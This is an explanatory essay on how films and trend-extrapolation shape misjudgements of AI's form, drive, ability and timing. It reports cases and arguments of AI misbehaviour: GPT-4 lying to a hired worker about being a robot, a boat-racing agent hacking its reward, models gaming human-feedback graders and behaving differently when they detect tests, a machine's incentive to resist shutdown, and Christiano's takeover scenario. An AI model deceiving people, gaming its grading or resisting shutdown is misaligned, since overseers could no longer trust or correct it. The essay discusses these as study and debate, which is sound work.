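# How science fiction and trend extrapolation shape public misunderstanding of AI

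## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Many researchers and commentators say that the public misjudges artificial intelligence (AI) for two reasons. The first is that people get their idea of what AI will become from science fiction, above all from the takeover story, a stock plot in which a machine gains its own will and turns on humanity or rules it. The second is that they estimate when this will happen by extrapolation, which means predicting the future by extending a measured trend.

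The Royal Society's *AI narratives* project traces the common idea of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to centuries of stories. The idea is still current. Introducing the long history of killer AI in cinema in September 2026 on *Cineplexity*, a film programme on American public radio, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) said that such films now "feel more real than ever".

It is a mistake to treat an invented story, knowingly or not, as if it showed what is likely to happen. Critics call this reasoning from fictional evidence. A belief someone got from a film can still be true, and people who have never seen a science fiction film can reach badly wrong conclusions by extending a trend line on a chart.

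### Four ways to be wrong about AI

"Misjudging AI" covers at least four errors:

- Form: what kind of thing AI is. Someone who expects a metal humanoid may not notice the AI in a program that sorts job applications.
- Drive: what makes an AI act as it does. In the takeover story the machine wakes up and wants freedom or power. A real system could do great harm without any such wish, because it carries out a badly framed instruction or because its owners point it at the wrong target.
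- Ability: what AI can do. People can rate it too high on one task and too low on another.
- Timing: when a given ability will arrive.

People can expect too much or too little of AI, or expect it too early or too late, but picturing a robot instead of a data centre is an error of form, which has no such direction. An error of form can still push an estimate of ability either way, which matters for any dispute over whether people "overrate" AI. For example, a viewer who expects a walking robot may be terrified of AI in general but unimpressed by a chatbot.

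### The takeover story

Thinking machines appeared in fiction long before rebellious ones. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) starts with Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), where an inventor has built an enormous engine that lets "the most ignorant Person" write books on philosophy, politics and mathematics. Swift's engine has no goals and poses no threat. It resembles a chatbot somewhat more than most later robots do, in both form and ability.

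The rebellion arrived with *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that premiered in Prague in January 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. In it, a factory makes artificial workers, and a scientist gives one of them, Radius, an unusually large brain. Radius refuses to serve, says "I want to be master over others," and later leads the revolt that ends human rule. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, writes that the play owes a substantial debt to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and sees echoes of its robot, a slave about to break loose, in HAL 9000, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the Terminator. Jordan also reads the play as an attack on mechanisation. Its humans are doomed before Radius does anything because they can no longer have children.

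Čapek came to dislike what audiences had made of his robots. In a newspaper column of June 1935, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (translated 1996), he complained about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world. He wrote that his own robots came from chemistry and had no cogwheels. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in a mechanism. He was accusing his public of errors about both the form of robots and their drive. The robots in his play do rebel, so he was objecting only to the idea that mechanical ones could. He also conceded defeat, on the ground that the world had wanted mechanical robots because it believed in machines more than in life. The complaint that people mistake a story for a technical prospect therefore dates back to at least 1935, when Čapek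 made it about his own play.

Later versions changed the machine's body and its motive. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), co-written with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the machine is HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer that the audience knows mainly as a calm voice and a camera lens. HAL kills most of the crew. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), released as a film in 1970, the United States builds a computer to run its nuclear defences. Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart, links up with it and takes command of the world. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, contrasts Colossus with "the neurotic HAL" and describes a machine that develops ambitions of its own. But Colossus's task was to prevent war, and it does so by ruling everybody, so one could equally call it a machine that carries out its assignment too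 thoroughly. *The Terminator* (1984) brought back the metal body, with a defence network called Skynet that starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid killers after the survivors.

In most of these plots the machine "wakes up" at some point, a device that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces from *Colossus* into novels of the 2000s. The computer then changes from equipment into a character with motives an audience can follow. This is anthropomorphism, imagining a machine as having human traits. Dramatists need it, but that gives engineers no reason to expect human traits in real machines.

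### Traffic between fiction and research

Scientists as well as playwrights contributed to the takeover idea. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, who laid much of the groundwork of computing, warned that a machine that can think might think better than people do. He added that even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, discusses this warning alongside HAL, the computer that an astronaut disconnects in a 1968 film.

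I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, turned the worry into an argument. Good (1962) reasoned that once engineers had a machine about as bright as a small lizard, a far larger budget would probably get them to a human baby, and a little more money to "the baby Newton". They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and Good guessed that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Writers now usually say superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Good argued that because designing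 machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument requires each round of redesign to improve the machine enough to make the next round possible, which he mostly asserted rather than showed. It does not require the machine to become conscious or resent anyone. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

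Good knew that the idea appeared in fiction. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes him calling his remarks "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". Barrat also quotes his impatience with the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good took this as proof that very intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion, since an ultraintelligent machine might cost perhaps only twice as much as a human-level one. His response is an early statement of the view that people expect too little of AI. In 1965 Good thought human survival depended on building the machine soon. By 1998, in a biographical note written for an award ceremony, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition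 would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Kubrick consulted Good for *2001*. *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good spent the rest of his career, describes a short trip to Hollywood in 1967, while an archivist there places the work before Good's move to America that year. The archivist's statement that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good is a guess. Clarke's debt to Good is explicit in the novel, which, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, explains HAL by saying that in the 1980s Good and Marvin Minsky had shown how neural networks could generate themselves, so that people could grow artificial brains.

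Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was a real adviser too. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalled Kubrick asking whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. He had answered that the voices would be very good but that he doubted the machines would understand what they were saying very well. In the film, HAL understands everything and can even read the astronauts' lips. If Minsky remembered correctly, the film went well beyond its adviser's forecast. But David Stork, who edited *HAL's Legacy*, a book comparing HAL with real computers, says Minsky expected rapid and broad progress in making computers see, reason and have common sense. Minsky was speaking some forty years later and knew how the year 2001 had turned out, so Stork's version deserves at least as much weight. It also fits what Minsky told the BBVA Foundation, whose *‘2001’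 and artificial intelligence* (2018) reports him blaming the absence of human-level machines on a lack of money and people. A critic at Danny Reviews, writing on *HAL's Legacy*, concludes that the film's failures over HAL reflect the discipline's failed predictions more than Clarke's and Kubrick's errors. That seems right about what HAL could do and when. The film also influenced scientists. Stork credits it with leading him into science and says it deeply influenced most of his colleagues.

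Vernor Vinge, a science fiction novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, drew on both fiction and trend extrapolation. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. Computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and "based largely on this trend" Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Some of his imagery came from fiction. He wrote that large computer networks might "wake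 up", and he illustrated the speed of the change with a Greg Bear story in which it takes hours. He thought science fiction writers may have felt the problem first, when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge is an excellent example of someone who took his picture of AI from novels and his date from a chart, but he also explained how the chart might fail. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could mean that computers of the time were ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress might begin to level off in the early 2000s, and machines would never wake up.

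### Three ways to extend a trend

Vinge's doubt was about the shape of a curve, and three shapes matter here. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its doubling time is constant. It makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out nearly exponential, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling.

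Suppose that some measure of AI, such as the length of task it can complete (its "time horizon"), was 0.5 hours four months ago and is 1 hour now. If *t* is the number of months from today, a straight line through those readings is 1 + 0.5 × *t*/4. Doubling every four months is 2^(*t*/4). An S-curve with a ceiling of 4 hours and the same early doubling time is 4 / (1 + 3 × 2^(−*t*/4)).

| | Straight line | Four-month doubling | S-curve, ceiling 4 hours |
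|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months ago | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| In 1 year | 2.5 | 8 | 2.9 |
| In 2 years | 4 | 64 | 3.8 |

The S-curve misses the older reading by about four minutes. Forcing it through both readings exactly raises its forecast for a year from now from 2.9 hours to 3.2, which changes nothing important. The three curves nearly agree up to today, but a year from now the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest.

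A longer record helps only partly. Extended back a year, the straight line gives minus half an hour, which is impossible, so it can be ruled out. Doubling gives 7.5 minutes and the S-curve just under 10, a gap small enough for ordinary measurement error to hide. The example also only assumes the S-curve's ceiling. If the ceiling is 400 hours, the S-curve gives 7.9 hours after a year, almost the same as doubling forever.

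The common warning that "linear extrapolation misleads" can mean two opposite things. Someone who expects steady additions while the quantity is doubling forecasts too little, 2.5 hours when the result is 8. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes continued doubling, so if the ceiling is near, the forecast is too high, at 8 hours when the result is 2.9. Even a straight line on an ordinary chart is too low against the S-curve after one year and too high after two. The warning is of little use unless the speaker says which axis they mean and whether they think the forecast will be too low or too high.

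People who agree that stories and trends mislead the public draw different conclusions. Some think films about AI takeovers and steeply rising trend curves make people overestimate both what AI can do and how soon it will do more. Others think people underestimate AI because films make the danger look like fantasy and because people intuitively expect change to be slow and steady. Still others care less about whether the forecasts are accurate than about who gains from them, and argue that stories about AI influence where attention and power go whether or not they come true.

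## The case that films and rising curves make people overrate AI

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) criticizes at length how films portray AI. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote the report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, after four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and people from industry. According to the report, popular stories give AI a human body and go to extremes of hope or fear, for reasons that have little to do with the technology. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, and film and television need human actors. Stories also need conflict, so a future in which AI works well makes a dull film, and studios prefer to finance whatever sold last time. British news outlets often illustrate articles on AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.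 Japanese storytellers more often make the machine a friend, and the report gives the robot cat Doraemon as an example.

The report calls the result a "disconnect from the reality of the technology", because the stories focus on a small part of AI research or on things "decades if not centuries away". High hopes can inflate a bubble, and when it bursts the public loses confidence in the field. Critics of nuclear power were still quoting a 1954 promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" decades later. False fears can distract from privacy, biased decisions and fragile digital infrastructure, and can lead governments to regulate unnecessarily. But some workshop participants thought fear had helped the nuclear industry build safety into its culture.

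The report summarises expert discussion and does not measure how films affect their audiences. It cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that films about AI repeatedly raise the question of who is in control, but this is evidence only about the films. The report's timescale is also out of date, since AI agents now work for long stretches on software projects without help. The complaint that films give people the wrong idea of AI's form and motives does not depend on that timescale. The Royal Society has archived the project's web page, with a warning that it may not reflect the Society's current position.

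### One performance taken for general competence

Most criticism of how people extend trends has come from inside the field. The roboticist Brooks (2017), who had run a large computing laboratory at MIT, listed seven habits that lead to bad predictions about AI. People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They credit future machines with magical powers, infer broad competence from one good performance and read too much into words like "learn". They also assume exponential growth, imagine the future as Hollywood films show it, and expect new technology to spread much faster than it does. Only one of the seven habits concerns films, and Brooks thought people would probably underestimate AI in the long run.

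He illustrates the competence error with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the photograph that way can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question. Inferring broad competence from a single performance works well with people, and the error is to do the same with machines.

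The computer scientist Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found a similar error in how researchers judge their own progress. They treat every success on a narrow task as progress along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. Mitchell calls this the first-step fallacy, a term she takes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who took it from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell adds that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Chess is hard for humans and proved fairly easy for computers, while walking down a crowded pavement is the reverse, so a computer's win at chess is little evidence that it could manage the walk.

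Mitchell also blames wishful naming. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell applies this to benchmarks, the sets of tasks used to score AI systems. When a machine beat the human score on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines claimed that computers understood language better than people. The test covered only a narrow version of that skill, and a machine could pass parts of it by exploiting statistical shortcuts. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) criticises President Trump for urging the United Nations in September 2026 to call frontier AI "super intelligence", and argues that such language distorts understanding and misdirects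 public concern.

### What progress has done to these arguments

Several of the premises no longer hold. A current chatbot answers all of Brooks's Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but in May 2026 Google said that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter sceptical of sudden upheaval. They pointed out that Google's "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that the company had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. Even so, they accepted that there was "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

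Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots now do it routinely. She also doubted that intelligence could exist without a body, but bodiless systems trained largely on text have since done a great deal of intellectual work. Her examples of the first-step fallacy were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue and Watson fit her description well. But GPT-3 led directly to today's chatbots and coding agents, so whoever called it a step was right at least about the direction.

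The warning against inferring general competence has held up better. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that recent gains are greatest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and says little about physical work or tasks with no clear test of success. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. An employer who sees an agent finish a difficult job once still does not know how often it will fail at easier ones.

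### Curves that stop

Brooks used his own sales pitch to illustrate what he called exponentialism. While raising money for MIT, he showed sponsors that the music storage $400 bought in an iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the largest iPhone, which cost more than $400, had 256. The growth stopped because buyers could already carry all their music.

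Brooks says an exponential trend can fail in three ways: demand can become saturated, the trend can reach a physical limit, or the process may never have been exponential. Chip-makers reached a physical limit when they had too few electrons left to keep halving the number they used. Brooks put AI in the last category. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had taken thirty years to succeed, and he saw its success as an isolated event that didn't follow from any law.

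That judgement now looks doubtful. The chart that Marcus criticises runs from software tasks that take a person a minute to tasks that take sixteen hours, almost ten doublings. Whatever the chart's faults, that is too much sustained improvement to be an isolated event. Marcus objects to extending the curve, a habit he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A 7.5-pound newborn that kept doubling its weight every four months would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday, but a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep growing at that rate.

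The comparison with a baby's growth shows that doubling must end, but not when. People know roughly where a baby's growth stops because they have seen adults, but nobody has seen a finished AI. Marcus names possible limits, including energy, chips and problems whose answers a computer cannot formally check. Researchers would have to estimate each limit separately before using it to predict whether the next three doublings will happen.

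### Fast capabilities, slow effects

A newer version of the position does not depend on AI being weak or progress stalling. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything. They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species.

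The main argument concerns the gap between what a model can do and its effects in the world. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from one to the other into four stages, using software writing as the example. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a language model. A company then turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor, and early adopters use that to make simple apps. Finally, people and institutions reorganise around it, perhaps until everyone has custom software. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go, and a better model mostly speeds up the first.

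Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean they use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12 per cent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Ethan Zuckerman writes in Prospect that nine years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models and employed 55 per cent more radiologists. One hospital proves little about the profession, and demand for scans may also have grown, but the case shows that a hospital can adopt AI heavily without cutting the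 staff that AI was supposed to replace.

On this view, anyone who uses a capability chart to predict when mass unemployment will arrive gets the timing wrong, even if the chart is perfect. The two authors accept that this makes their position hard to disprove, because a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against it. They do make two predictions that could fail. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

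Kapoor and Narayanan regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that human ability comes less from biology than from command of tools, including AI, so humans become more capable as AI improves. Many limits on an AI system's power come from institutions and from what its owners permit, and the system cannot remove those by redesigning itself. They warn that drastic measures based on the prospect of superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their newsletter argued in May 2026 that such "extraordinary" interventions tend to restrict activity before any harm has appeared, burden companies that are not directly responsible for it, and bypass ordinary democratic procedure. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, and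 rival states can match the leading models within months. The newsletter recommends resilience instead, meaning stronger defences across the rest of society.

The slow-adoption argument does not cover every way AI could cause harm. The newsletter itself says that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same must be true of a misbehaving AI system that already has access to a company's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about takeover must therefore rest on a separate claim in their guide, that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A reader could reject that claim while accepting everything they say about radiologists.

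Critics also dispute the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the pair are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035 but says this is the wrong question. In the version on the forum LessWrong, the blogger calls it a non sequitur to argue that a technology must be continuous with earlier ones because its effects arrive gradually at first.

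Kapoor and Narayanan have shifted their position on self-improvement, the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. Their 2025 guide said that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, but conceded in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, perhaps through self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and listed the prospects of self-improvement among the topics on which the world needs evidence. The change is sensible, but it makes their dismissal of superintelligence depend partly on evidence that nobody has yet.

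### Stories told about language models

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), an essay by Amanda Gefter, extends the complaint from films to anecdotes that people present as fact. Gefter opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two television programmes and in a newspaper. In Harari's version, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Harari concluded that AI can already manipulate people. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and argues that tales of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate us reveal more about people than about language models.

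Harari's version makes the model sound as if it planned the whole scheme itself. But the Alignment Research Center researchers who ran the experiment suggested Taskrabbit and operated the website for the model. This makes the story weaker evidence of drive, but it is still fairly good evidence of ability, because the model produced a lie that fooled someone.

The best reply to Gefter builds on this. Even if a language model has no wishes and merely continues text in the way its training data make likely, those data include many scenes in which a threatened computer lies or locks the doors. A model with access to email and a bank account could continue such a scene with real messages and real payments, which would do the same harm even if the model had taken the plot from a story. The story explanation does affect the remedy. If the behaviour is a kind of role-play, it should appear or disappear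 depending on how people frame the situation, and developers can try changing the training data, the instructions or the model's access. If it persists across very different framings, role-play becomes a worse explanation. Gefter's argument is therefore good reason to doubt that a model has human motives, but it gives little reason to leave the model unsupervised.

### From "like a film" to "unlikely"

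People often go further and treat a scenario's resemblance to a film as a reason to think it improbable. Probability theory shows what that step would require. Let *S* be a scenario, such as people losing control of an AI system, and *F* the fact that a famous film resembles it. Then:

odds of *S* given *F* = prior odds of *S* × P(*F* if *S* is true) / P(*F* if *S* is false)

If studios would have made the film either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The resemblance counts against *S* only if studios are more likely to film a scenario when it is not going to happen. The reasons in the 2018 report, such as the need for conflict and a taste for whatever sold before, give no grounds to think they are. Science fiction can also show too little progress. Brooks points out that the computer in the 1966 *Star Trek*, set three centuries ahead, looked laughable within thirty years.

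Resemblance to a film matters in two situations. First, someone who believes a claim only because of a film should drop that reason and rely on the other evidence, which may still support a probability above zero. Second, a detailed plot is less likely than its outcome alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an AI system. If that happens, there is a one-in-two chance that the machine is conscious, a one-in-two chance that a conscious machine hates people, and a one-in-ten chance that such a machine has a humanoid body. The film's version then has a probability of 0.25 per cent. Ruling it out still leaves a 9.75 per cent chance of losing control in some other way.

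Brooks's objection to Hollywood scenarios is better than simply pointing out that they resemble films, because it identifies a specific mistake. Films change one thing and leave the rest of the world alone, so the detective in *Blade Runner* calls a nearly human robot from a pay phone. Brooks argues that people would actually meet "really grumpy machines" long before murderous ones, and would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. This assumes that abilities grow in visible steps and that people act on what they see. Sinha traces the alarm of September 2026 to a security incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The warning may sound like a film, but engineers can investigate the incident. If people dismissed every early report because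 it sounded like a film, meeting grumpy machines first would not protect them.

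## The case that films and slow intuition make people underrate AI

Another group of writers agrees that films mislead people about AI but thinks they make people too relaxed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time he raised the subject, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains why even a sceptical reference to a film can spoil the discussion. LessWrong's *generalization from fictional evidence* traces the fallacy's name to a talk he gave in 2003.

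Authors choose events to suit the plot, so even a hundred novels are not a sample of what could happen. They must also commit to one course of events, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky shows the difference with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship with a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword, 20 per cent an iron crowbar and 45 per cent a black discus.

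The larger harm comes from the questions a film leads people to ask. Yudkowsky explains this in terms of bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. Suppose it takes 100 bits to single out the future shown in *The Matrix*. The first 98 would leave four possibilities, and the last two would pick one of them. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us all in capsules has skipped the first 98 bits and is arguing about the last two. That person is also likely to imagine a long war between humans and machines and ask who would win. They may never consider that there could be many kinds of artificial mind, or that the outcome might depend on how people build the first one.

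Films can have this effect even on people who don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But people do ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" as if they were citing a historical precedent. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was treating a fictional character as real evidence.

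Yudkowsky's evidence is his memory of his own conversations. His argument also doesn't show whether people underrate or overrate AI, since someone who treats *The Matrix* as a precedent could easily end up too frightened of it.

### Disasters that make bad films

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we should expect to overestimate the likelihood of whatever makes a good story. He called this good-story bias. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to take its place. He thought this may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". A quick human defeat has the same problem, because the humans have to last for the length of the film.

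Bostrom's remedy for this bias is to lower one's confidence in dramatic scenarios and raise it in boring ones. He thought this might increase one's estimate of the total probability of catastrophe. For example, someone who has only ever thought about a robot war may rightly find it unlikely and have given no probability to any other catastrophe. For that person, the correction subtracts very little from the total and may add a lot.

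Films may lead people to underrate boring scenarios, but Bostrom offered no measurements of this effect, and most boring scenarios never happen either. Good-story bias also partly supports the view that films cause undue alarm, since the same viewer could overrate the risk of a war with robots and underrate the risk of an accident with software.

### A capable system with the wrong goal

Bostrom's own example of an AI disaster would make a poor film. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked, though it has no grudge against them.

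Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has made this argument more prominently than almost anyone. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He reasons that if a machine's objective includes only some of the things people care about, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't hinder its objective and may help slightly. For example, a program that runs a chemical plant might have an objective that covers output and cost but not the river. If dumping waste in the river saves a penny a tonne, the program will dump all of it. A better optimiser will find more savings of this kind, so greater ability makes the problem worse.

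The same reasoning applies to the scene in which a machine resists the off switch. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell points out that a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is off. The robot therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death.

Small versions of the problem are easy to produce. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, describes an agent the company trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

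People who dismiss warnings about AI because they "sound like science fiction" are usually picturing the conscious, hateful robots in films. Russell's argument does not assume that AI will be conscious or hateful, so these people are mistaken when they think that refuting the film scenario also refutes the engineers' warnings.

When people say "it sounds like science fiction", they sometimes mean that nobody has told them how it would happen. That is a fair complaint, and the boat example only partly answers it, because OpenAI could see what had gone wrong and change the reward. A disaster requires a system capable enough to keep people from noticing or correcting the mistake. Russell's side disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will build such a system and whether they could control it. Narayanan and Kapoor think control doesn't look especially hard.

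### Christiano's version of the worry

In three talks in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, Paul Christiano gave an account of how this could happen. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the Taskrabbit experiment, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The talks were that year's Hinton Lectures, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) describes the series as bringing AI safety researchers to a public audience.

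Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the speakers' criticism that this method rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping. A high score usually means a helpful answer as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, an answer that only looks good scores just as well, and more capable models are better at producing such answers. According to Field, models are already learning to game the grading. Hinton made the general point that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

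Christiano added that models can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, and his own claim is harder to refute because a sceptic can no longer simply point to a model that passed. Researchers can partly address this by making some tests as similar to ordinary use as possible and checking whether the model behaves differently in them.

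Christiano opened the first lecture by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. This outcome closely matches the takeover story, but the cause differs because Christiano's machines take over by pursuing whatever their training happened to reward.

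Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as possible. A few days later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants developers to slow down now by not training bigger and smarter models, though Gibbs notes that he did not call for abandoning AI.

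These figures are one expert's judgement, and they are less well supported than the mechanism, because people can already observe a model gaming its grader but can't yet observe one becoming able to defeat a government. A person could therefore accept everything Christiano says about training and still doubt the three-year estimate.

The coverage also shows how a technical warning can come to sound more like a film. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Wells's article is subtitled "AI will probably kill most of us". The most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50 per cent, so the subtitle claims much more than Christiano did in that sentence. A reader who finds the subtitle absurd has not yet considered his argument about training.

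### How people extend a curve

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people greatly underestimate exponential growth, whatever the subject, so films can't be the whole explanation for underrating AI.

For *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a short series of figures, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to predict a later value by intuition. One series ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and participants had to predict the value for 1979. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the correct value is roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

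Wagenaar and Sagaria also found a simple formula for the error. If the true series multiplies by *e*^*b* in each period, people continue it as if it multiplied by

α × *e*^(β*b*)

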